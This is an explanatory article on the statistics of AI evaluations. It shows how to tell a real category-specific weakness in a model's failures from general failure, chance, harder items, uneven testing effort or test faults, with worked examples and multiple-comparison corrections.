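# Spurious Localization of Failures in AI Evaluations: Telling a Local Weakness from General Failure and Noise

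## What a local failure is, and what can be mistaken for one

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, and a judge (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) decides whether each response counts as a failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of items the system attempted. Most evaluations now test large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. Some measure ability, such as skill at chemistry questions, and others measure safety, such as whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

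Designers usually sort the items into categories in advance, by subject or type of harm, and publish a failure rate for each. A category is one kind of slice, which is any subset of items, including one noticed only after seeing the results. When failures cluster in a slice, most readers conclude that the system is weak there, and sometimes they are right. Spurious localization is the mistake of drawing that conclusion when the system has no special weakness in the slice and the cluster has another cause, such as chance or an error in the test.

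Developers read results by category because an overall average gives them little to act on. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 found that, without a product's standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the shortfall came from illegal substances, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details, a problem developers can work on. A breakdown is less helpful when the worst category is a catch-all. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark that breaks down its results to find the most vulnerable types of content, "Other" had the highest rate of unsafe responses.

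It is easy to infer a cause too quickly from a high failure rate. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused none of the requests in the disinformation and copyright categories of AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, and suggests that its safety training had neglected those areas. That may be true, but the model could also have refused none of these requests because they looked less harmful than the others.

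### An example with 400 prompts

Suppose a safety test has 20 harm categories with 20 prompts each. The system fails on 40 of the 400 prompts, or 10%. The failures by category, from worst to best, are 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Failures in the category (of 20 prompts) | Failure rate | Number of categories | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 5 |
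| 4 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 10% | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 5% | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| All | 10% | 20 | 40 |

A report on the test calls the worst category, at 25%, the system's weak spot.

The size of a claimed local weakness is the failure rate in the slice minus the rate in the rest of the test. If the slice has f failures in n items, and the whole test has F failures in N items, the difference is f/n − (F − f)/(N − n). Here that is 5/20 − 35/380, or 25% − 9.2%, which is about 16 percentage points. At the overall failure rate of 10%, a slice of 20 items would have two failures, so the apparent weakness comes from only three extra failures.

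These are observed rates, measured on these particular prompts. The true rate is the share of prompts the system would fail if given an endless supply of the same kind. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes much the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the testers could have drawn other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the wider universe. Calling a category a weak spot is a claim about that wider universe, because the 20 prompts matter only as a sample of it.

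A category of 20 is not unusually small. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, names the "most broken" harm categories for a panel of models, but notes that many of its subcategories contain only one to five harmful behaviors. It sensibly ranks only subcategories with at least five, though in a subcategory of five a single behavior can still move the rate by 20 percentage points.

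### Five explanations for the same cluster

The worst category may be a local weakness, meaning that the system's true failure rate there is higher than its overall ability and the difficulty of the prompts would predict. This could happen if, for instance, training included few examples of that type of harm.

Alternatively, the system may have about the same true failure rate in every category, with the differences in the table due to chance. This is general failure plus noise. Some category has to come out worst, and we can calculate how often chance alone would produce a table like this one.

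General failure is common enough in real tests, and it is easy to overlook when a few categories stand out. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) used a design close to the example, testing 72 models on 30 scenarios in each of nine categories. Meta's Llama models had high violation rates in every category, with peaks in privacy violation and emergency delay. A team that fixed only the peaks would still have an unsafe robot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether 15 models stayed safe when they had to piece together a harmful request from a long text, and examined whether failures were confined to particular types of harm. Failures appeared in all seven categories. Cybercrime looked especially bad, with safety rates between 31.0% and 35.5% across three ways of breaking up the request. But a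 catch-all category of only seven requests ranged from 30.5% to 46.7%, so in one of the three it did slightly worse than cybercrime did in any.

Some prompts are also harder than others. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found overall failure rates from 2.3% to 58.0% across seven models, and all seven failed three of the prompts. If three such prompts were in one category of the 400-prompt test, all seven models would fail at least 15% of that category. Whole subjects can also differ in difficulty. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were harder for them than the physics or biology questions. So a low chemistry score on that test is weak evidence that any one of those models has a problem with chemistry.

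The way testers collect prompts can also affect difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. If a team has gathered more of those cases for one type of harm than for another, the types will differ in difficulty before any new model is tested.

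Uneven testing effort is a fourth possibility. In the simplest case, one category gets more prompts than the others. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study of safety training, 67.13% of the safety prompts fell into one category, "Illicit", so a model with the same failure rate in every category would produce about two-thirds of its failures there. Dividing each category's failures by its number of prompts corrects for this, but not for differences in the testers' skill or persistence. These differences especially affect red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, because experts who try fifty times are more likely to achieve a goal than a script that tries once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about relative safety come from comparing attack success rates (the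 share of red-team goals that a judge counts as achieved) that aren't comparable. They discuss comparisons between systems and between attack methods, but their argument applies equally well to two harm categories within one system.

Finally, an apparent local failure may come from a test fault, which is an error in the items, answer key, scoring or software that is recorded as a failure of the system. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, nineteen days after publication because of a misconfiguration. That fault affected a whole evaluation, but a faulty answer key can distort the results for just one subject.

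Strict grading can make a category look weak in a table of results, as a grading fault can, even though it isn't a fault. Anthropic deliberately grades its single-turn safety test conservatively, and many of the responses about illegal substances that counted as failures actively discouraged drug use. In its tests of longer conversations, each risk area has its own grading rubric, and the company warns readers not to compare scores across categories, so those scores cannot show that a model is weaker in one category than in another.

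Testers can distinguish the five explanations by retesting the system on a fresh sample, meaning items that played no part in suggesting the weakness.

| Explanation | Fresh prompts, same procedure | Fresh prompts, suspected cause removed |
|---|---|---|
| Local weakness | The rate stays above the rest | The rate still stays above the rest |
| General failure plus noise | The rate falls to about 10%, and another category probably comes out worst | There is no special cause to remove |
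| Harder items | The rate stays high, for comparable systems too | The gap closes when the prompts match the others in difficulty |
| Uneven testing effort | The rate stays high | The gap closes when every category gets the same effort |
| Test fault | The rate stays high if the fault is in the scoring or software, and falls if it was in the old prompts | The gap closes when the testers correct the fault |

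A simple retest therefore exposes noise well but does little to distinguish between the other explanations. Even a real weakness will usually look milder on a retest, because the category was noticed for its extreme result, and extreme results tend to be partly due to luck (regression to the mean). A fall in the failure rate from 25% to 18% would not show that the weakness was imaginary.

A larger gap makes chance a less plausible explanation but doesn't rule out the others. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives results for several versions of Mistral-Large on 300 harmful requests. The version labelled "Helpful" complied with 47 of 65 requests for misinformation (72%) and 58 of the other 235 (25%). Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, but the misinformation requests may have looked more innocent than the rest, or the judge, itself a language model,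 may have applied a looser standard of compliance to them.

### A real weakness behind a good average

A cluster of failures can also reflect a real local weakness, and the best-known example comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled a photographed face as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chose the countries to balance skin type and gender, and compared error rates for four groups.

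| Program | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. A customer who saw only the overall error rate could not have known that the errors were concentrated in this group.

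This gets worse when the affected group is small, because the overall failure rate is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of the items. In IJB-A, a US government face benchmark of the time, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people. At that share, IBM's error rate of 34.7% for the group would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the overall figure.

Chance can't explain the finding. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's program misclassified about 56 of them, when its overall error rate would predict about 17. Photo quality was a more plausible explanation, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the images had comparable resolution and the parliament included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. The pattern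 held, with Microsoft's program misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, since the errors might have come from facial geometry or styles of presenting gender that were correlated with skin tone and rare in the training data.

All three programs did worst on the same group, but probably not because those faces are harder for any program to classify. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs after all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Because the retest used the same benchmark, the improvement may not fully carry over to other photographs, but programs could evidently classify these faces. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not examined, still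 had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the group, with overall rates below 9%.

More recent work suggests that averages can hide failures even in large slices of a test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied tests of how models cope with data unlike their training data. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on these tests too. The researchers found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a test, where models that did better on familiar data did worse. However, they found these subsets with a search algorithm, and a search for bad slices will tend to turn up something.

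A reader of category results can make two opposite errors. The first is to report a weak spot that isn't real and spend effort on a category that is no worse than the others. The second is to miss or dismiss a real one, as anyone who trusted the overall accuracy of the face programs would have. With a fixed amount of data, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A threshold strict enough to exclude five failures in 20 will also exclude some categories whose true failure rate is 25%.

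Common practice does little to help readers judge which error they face. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, each presenting a benchmark for language models. About four in five articles gave scores for subsets of their test. That figure is approximate because the reviewers recorded 454 answers (363 yes and 91 no) for the 445 articles, and two reviewers agreed on this question only 70.7% of the time in a sample of 46 articles. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if all 71 also gave subset scores, roughly three in five of all the benchmarks gave subset scores without any such statistics.

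## How chance concentrates failures

A system can be equally likely to fail in every category and still have one category that looks clearly worse than the others. We can calculate how large a gap to expect by using the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in n independent tries that each fail with probability p.

Score each prompt 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average score is p. A score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of failures in n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n to get a rate divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance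 between the observed rate and the true one:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a category of 20 prompts with a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/20), or 6.7 percentage points. For the whole 400-prompt test at the same rate, it is 1.5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it for one category takes 80 prompts instead of 20.

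The same distribution gives the probability of each possible count, so we can use it to calculate the table we should expect from a system with no weak spot.

| Failures in 20 prompts | Probability if the true rate is 10% | Expected number of categories (of 20) | Categories in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 3.8 | 3 |
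| 4 | 0.090 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0.011 | 0.2 | 0 |

The example matches the expected numbers about as closely as whole numbers can, so the table gives no reason to think that the worst category is unusually weak. It could still be, since one category with a true failure rate of 25% among 19 ordinary ones could easily produce the same table.

### From one category to the worst of twenty

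Suppose a team had suspected a particular category before running the test. If the category's true failure rate were 10%, it would show five or more failures with probability 0.043. Many researchers would call that result statistically significant.

But the report in the example would have highlighted whichever category had the most failures, so the relevant probability is that at least one of the 20 has five or more. Each category has four or fewer with probability 0.957, so all 20 do with probability 0.957^20, or about 0.41. A system with no weak spot will therefore show at least one category with a failure rate of 25% or more with probability 0.59. For six or more failures, the probability is 0.011 for a given category and 0.20 for at least one of the 20.

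A more detailed breakdown makes an alarming worst category more likely, even when the system and the number of prompts per category stay the same. The chance of seeing at least one category with a failure rate of 25% or higher would be 0.20 with five categories and 0.89 with 50. Formal corrections for multiple tests start from this calculation.

### Why small categories come first and last

Real benchmarks rarely have equal categories. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, gives AI agents real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and checks their fixes with hidden tests. Its tasks fall naturally into categories by project repository. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) uses these categories to break down Claude Opus 4.7's results on 50 of the tasks, of which the model failed 23 (46%).

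| Repository | Failures | Tasks | Failure rate | Standard error if the true rate is 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pytest | 2 | 2 | 100% | 35 points |
| Sphinx | 2 | 2 | 100% | 35 points |
| Requests | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50 points |
| Pylint | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50 points |
| Astropy | 3 | 4 | 75% | 25 points |
| SymPy | 5 | 12 | 42% | 14 points |
| Django | 6 | 17 | 35% | 12 points |
| scikit-learn | 2 | 6 | 33% | 20 points |
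| Matplotlib | 1 | 4 | 25% | 25 points |
| xarray | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50 points |

The repositories with the highest and lowest scores have one or two tasks each, while the two largest repositories score in the middle. A repository with one task can only score 0% or 100%, so it always falls at one end of the range. Someone looking for the model's weakest repository would be choosing among four that have six tasks in total.

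Chance results in small groups are easy to mistake for a pattern. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens SWE-bench's hidden tests, reports the share of tasks it strengthened in each repository of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. It highlights small repositories such as seaborn and Flask, at 100%, but seaborn has only two tasks and Flask has one. The method worked on 251 of the 500 tasks, so it would strengthen all three by chance about one time in eight. The evidence of a real difference is much stronger for Sphinx, which ranks only fourth. The method strengthened 35 of its 44 tasks, almost four standard errors above the overall rate.

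Small categories sometimes do differ from the rest, and pooling them helps to distinguish a real difference from chance, which has no tendency to move them all the same way. In the Opus 4.7 results, the five repositories with one or two tasks had six failures in seven tasks. At a true failure rate of 46%, six or more would fail about 4% of the time. That is weak evidence, because the grouping came after the results. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma et al., 2026) found a much clearer link. Agents had to find and fix bugs, without bug reports, in 100 repositories with 4 to 239 known bugs each. The best model fixed 14.9% of the bugs in the 56 repositories with fewer than 25, and 2.2% in the 17 repositories with at least 75. Noise in individual small repositories would largely cancel out across 56 of them, so a likelier reason is that bugs are easier to find in a small codebase. Finding them was the hard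 part, since the same model fixed 75.3% when it was given the original bug reports for 20 of the repositories.

### A category's share of the failures

Ranking categories by failure rate favors small ones, while ranking them by number of failures or share of all failures favors large ones. The second mistake is a form of the base-rate fallacy.

Say a test has 200 items, of which 80 (40%) are about medicine, and a system fails 30 items, 12 of them medical. A summary could truthfully report that 40% of all failures were medical, and most readers would conclude that medicine is a problem. But the system failed 12 of 80 medical items and 18 of the 120 others, which is 15% in both cases. The share of failures means something only next to the share of items. Dividing one by the other gives the category's failure rate relative to the overall rate:

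(f/F) ÷ (n/N) = (f/n) ÷ (F/N)

A ratio of 1 means that the category has an average failure rate. The worst category in the 400-prompt test has 12.5% of the failures and 5% of the prompts, so its ratio is 2.5, the same as for a category with 25% of the failures and 10% of the prompts. For darker-skinned women in the face-analysis audit, the ratio is roughly 3 for all three programs.

*RepoGraph* (2024), which tested a tool that helps coding agents navigate a repository, contains an example of the mistake. It notes that Django and SymPy had the most unresolved issues, with 75 and 61, and suggests that their issues may be more complex. But those two repositories also had the most issues in total. The system resolved 39 of Django's 114 issues (34%), compared with its best overall rate of about 30%, so Django was if anything slightly easier than average. SymPy, at 16 of 77 (21%), may really have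 been harder, but the raw counts made the two look alike.

Django accounts for 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (46%), which makes this a constant risk for anyone who uses the benchmark. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly reports results for Django and for the other repositories separately.

### Prompts that share a template

The binomial calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and test builders often break that assumption. They write one template and fill in different names or substances, ask several questions about one passage, or run several tasks in one software environment. If the system fails one of these items, it will probably fail the others, so each extra item adds less information than an unrelated one would.

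Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. The correlation is 0 if items from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the system always passes or fails every item in a group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

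If the 20 prompts in a category come from 4 templates with 5 versions each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 20 prompts then count as 20/3, or about 7, independent prompts. The standard error rises from 6.7 to 11.6 percentage points, so a 25% failure rate is only 1.3 standard errors above 10%, down from 2.2. If the templates' failure rates vary as in the beta-binomial model, a standard model for grouped data, the probability of five or more failures in one category rises from 0.043 to about 0.16. If all 20 categories are built this way, at least one will reach five failures about 97% of the time.

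Writing more versions of each template barely helps. With 4 templates and ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of versions would give no more information than 4/0.5 = 8 independent prompts. The system may be bad at one of the templates, and that could be worth fixing, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the category.

The size of the effect varies widely between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to evaluation statistics from Anthropic, reports that standard errors that allow for grouping were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

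Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems generated from templates, ρ was 0.74 for the model tested. Samples of 100 problems from 100 templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time. Clustering by repository in SWE-bench had a much smaller effect, with a median ρ of 0.034, and much of that effect came from differences in task difficulty.

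A category with four templates can't provide a good estimate of its own ρ, because four groups are too few to show how much groups vary. Qiu estimated ρ from other data, either a pilot with different questions or earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. Widening the ordinary intervals with these estimates restored their coverage to 93–98%. But ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so an estimate from an older system is only approximate for a new one.

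### One answer per prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a prompt on one attempt and pass it on the next. Most tests record only one attempt per prompt. The binomial formula already accounts for this noise, but separating it out shows how much repeated attempts can help.

Let q be the probability that the system fails a particular prompt, and let τ² be the variance of q from prompt to prompt. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a pass rate when each task gets several attempts. The formula for a failure rate is the same. With n prompts and K attempts at each, it is

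(τ² + average of q(1 − q)/K) / n

More attempts per prompt shrink the second term but don't change the first. With one attempt per prompt, the two terms add up to p(1 − p)/n, as before.

In a category with a true failure rate of 10%, the system might always fail a tenth of the prompts and never fail the others. Repeating the test would then give the same failures every time and no new information about the category. At the other extreme, the system might fail each prompt on 10% of attempts. Ten attempts at each of the 20 prompts would then cut the standard error from 6.7 to 2.1 points. So if a team reruns the 20 prompts in its worst category and gets the same five failures, it has learned that the system reliably fails those five prompts, but not whether such prompts are more common in that category than in others or the sample happened to include five of them by chance.

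Real results fall between these extremes. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly across prompts from 0% to 100%. A second attempt at each prompt then removes a third of the variance, four attempts remove half, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, compared models on 60 tasks per programming language, with three attempts at each task. For Claude Opus 4.5 on Python, the extra attempts barely changed the standard error of 6.2 points, because the model nearly always solved a task three times or not at all. A Gemini model's results on Go varied more between attempts, and the extra attempts reduced its standard error from about 4.1 points to 3.3.

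Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, to remove the noise. Doing so changes the behavior under test. It can also turn a prompt the model fails 60% of the time into one it always fails, which moves the noise into the differences between prompts, where repeated attempts can't reduce it.

### Error bars for a category of 20

The usual 95% error bar is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed rate standing in for p. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions, but categories often have too few. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a large benchmark doesn't solve this, because each sub-task needs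 its own interval. For example, FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

In simulations with known true rates, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the truth 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed count unsurprising:

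(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96.

| Failures in 20 | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 1 | −5% to 15% | 1% to 24% |
| 2 | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 5 | 6% to 44% | 11% to 47% |

The normal approximation gives a category with no failures an interval containing only 0%, and for one to three failures its interval includes negative rates. In the 400-prompt test, 17 of the 20 categories would have one of these defects. A Bayesian interval that initially assumes all true rates are equally likely performed about as well as Wilson's in the simulations.

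Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a broader set of simulations for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass/fail rate. Both studies recommend against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results to build intervals, because its intervals were usually too narrow at these sizes. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgment call, but applying it to the Opus 4.7 table would have left only Django.

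Neither recommendation covers prompts that share templates. A common shortcut in survey work is to put the effective number of items into the Wilson formula. With 6.7 effective items in place of 20, the interval for the worst category widens from 11–47% to 6–62%.

Readers also tend to compare two categories by checking whether their error bars overlap, which is too strict a test because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, plot 83.4% intervals instead, because a gap between bars of that width corresponds roughly to significance at the 5% level. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is better still. In *SWE-rebench V2*, GLM-4.7 solved 27% of Python tasks and 17% of Go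 tasks, a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 7, which chance could easily explain. Opus 4.5's gap of 21 points, with a standard error of about 7, is much harder to attribute to chance.

Even a well-chosen interval assumes that the category was picked in advance. In the 400-prompt test, the Wilson interval for the worst category starts at 11%, above the overall rate of 10%. This does not confirm a weak spot, because a system without one would produce at least one such interval in 59% of tests.

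## Testing and pooling many categories

An interval for one category can't show whether the categories differ from each other. A team should check whether they do before asking about the worst one, because if all 20 have the same true failure rate, none of them is a local weakness.

### Do the categories differ at all?

The standard check is the chi-square test of homogeneity. It compares each category's failures with the number expected if the overall rate p applied everywhere, then adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its variance:

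χ² = Σ (f − np)² / (np(1 − p))

In the 400-prompt test, every category has two expected failures and a variance of 1.8. The worst category contributes 3²/1.8 = 5.0 to the statistic, and all 20 categories sum to 34/1.8, or 18.9. If the true rates are equal, the statistic averages 19, the number of categories minus one (its degrees of freedom). The failures are therefore almost exactly as uneven as we would expect by chance. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this uneven when the true rates are equal, is about 0.46.

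This result shows no sign of a difference but doesn't rule one out. If one category had a true failure rate of 25% and the other 19 had 10%, the test would reach significance only about one time in five. The test works better when many categories differ a little. With half at 5% and half at 15%, it would detect the difference a little under half the time.

The test also assumes that prompts are independent. Prompts that share templates violate this assumption, so the test detects false differences too often. A statistic of 45 would look like very strong evidence of differences (p = 0.0007), but dividing it by a design effect of 3 reduces it to 15, which is below the average expected from chance alone. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found similar excess variation in repeated runs of a math benchmark and an AI agent benchmark, and standard methods substantially understated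 the uncertainty.

*DEPART* (2026), a study of how unequally language models perform across languages, is a good example of testing for overall differences before looking for specific ones. It uses the result of an overall test across languages to justify a more detailed statistical model, which splits the differences into a part due to the language itself, a part specific to one AI model and a part specific to one benchmark. Only the part specific to an AI model would be a local weakness.

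### Correcting for 20 tests

A team may still want to test each category, especially if it fears that a single one is bad, but it then has to allow for the number of tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests at the 5% level produce about three false alarms when there are no real effects.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across the tests, at or below 5%, because that probability can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-alarm probabilities. With 20 categories, the threshold for each is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If the true failure rate is 10%, the probability of six or more failures in 20 prompts is 0.011, and the probability of seven or more is 0.0024. A category therefore needs at least seven failures, or 35%,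 before the team can call it weak.

That protection makes real weaknesses harder to detect. A category with a true failure rate of 25% would reach seven failures only about 21% of the time, so the team would usually miss it. Using 80 prompts per category would lower the threshold to a failure rate of 21% (17 failures) and raise the chance of catching the same weakness to about 80%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models on a leaderboard multiplies the number of items needed by 2.11. By the same formula, 20 comparisons would multiply it by about 1.9, so most of the increase comes with the first few tests.

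Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.05/(m − i + 1), and stops at the first one above its threshold (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026). The threshold rises after each p-value that passes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. To keep this rate at or below 5% when testing m categories, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, then flags the categories with the i smallest p-values.

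None of these methods flags anything in the example, where the smallest p-value is 0.043. They would disagree if the same 40 failures were distributed so that five categories had 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6 failures and the other 15 had at most one each.

| Rank | Failures in 20 | p-value | Bonferroni bar | Holm bar | Benjamini–Hochberg bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
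| 2 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0113 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first category. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five, because the fifth passes its threshold and the procedure then also flags every category with a smaller p-value. Each high failure rate is less likely to be a fluke when four other categories also have high rates.

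*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found the same pattern by planting effects in audit data for particular combinations of personal attributes, then checking which methods detected them. Holm flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. It therefore suits a team that will retest every flagged category on fresh prompts, while a team about to publish a claim or retrain a model has more reason to use Holm.

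*Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are consistent across groups of related items, applies Benjamini–Hochberg separately within each model. It reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05:

adjusted p for rank i = the smallest value of p(j) × m/j among ranks j ≥ i

For the worst category in the 400-prompt test, this gives 0.86. The 5% false discovery rate is an average over many uses of the method, so a particular list may be less than 95% correct. When no category is weak, every flag is false, so the method has at most a 5% chance of flagging anything, like the other two.

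All of these corrections depend on a complete count of the tests. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, discuss a claim that very attractive parents have more daughters. The published comparison, with a p-value of 0.015, was between parents at the top point of a five-point attractiveness scale and those at the other four. Counting the other ways to split the scale and the available survey waves, Gelman and his coauthors found 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the significance threshold to 0.0025. A team that looks at results by subject, by language and by prompt length, and then reports only the worst language, should count the tests in all three sets. A program that creates slices as it searches has no fixed list of tests to count, so it needs a method designed for that, such as alpha-investing.

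### Shuffling the failures

A permutation test derives its threshold from the data instead of a formula. The tester randomly reassigns the 400 results, 40 of them failures, to 20 categories of 20. This shuffle removes any real link between category and failure but preserves the category sizes and the total number of failures. The tester records the number of failures in the worst category, repeats the shuffle several thousand times, and counts how often that number is at least as high as in the real worst category.

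In the example, about 60% of shuffles produce a category with five or more failures, about 17% produce one with six or more, and about 3% produce one with seven or more. The threshold is therefore seven again, and the worst category is well below it. Because each shuffle records only the worst result, the method already accounts for searching all 20 categories.

With separate categories of equal size, shuffling gains little over Bonferroni. It helps more when slices overlap, such as "chemistry", "long questions" and "long chemistry questions". Bonferroni treats these as three unrelated tests, which makes its threshold too strict, while shuffling accounts for the overlap. For this reason, Gelman and colleagues mention permutation methods as a way to control false alarms while losing less power.

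If categories differ in size, the tester should record the smallest p-value in each shuffle rather than the highest failure rate, which will nearly always belong to a tiny category. If prompts share templates, the tester should move each template's prompts together. Shuffling them one by one would break up groups that tend to fail together, making the significance threshold too lenient. The same shuffles can also provide a p-value for the chi-square statistic. In the example, this is safer than the usual approximation, which works best with at least five expected failures per category, because there are only two.

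### A fixed bar or the rest of the test

A small p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis it tested. Suppose a developer requires a failure rate below 5% in each of 20 categories and tests 1,000 prompts per category. A system that fails 10% of prompts everywhere will fail about 100 per category, compared with the 50 expected at a 5% rate. All 20 categories will be significantly above the 5% limit, even after a Bonferroni correction. A report could truthfully list all 20 as unsafe, but the system has a general failure rather than a local weakness.

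A category can also meet a fixed limit on the failure rate and still be a real weak spot, for example if it fails 4% of the time while the others fail 1% of the time. A fixed limit is useful for deciding whether a system is good enough to release, but only a comparison with the rest of the test is evidence of localization.

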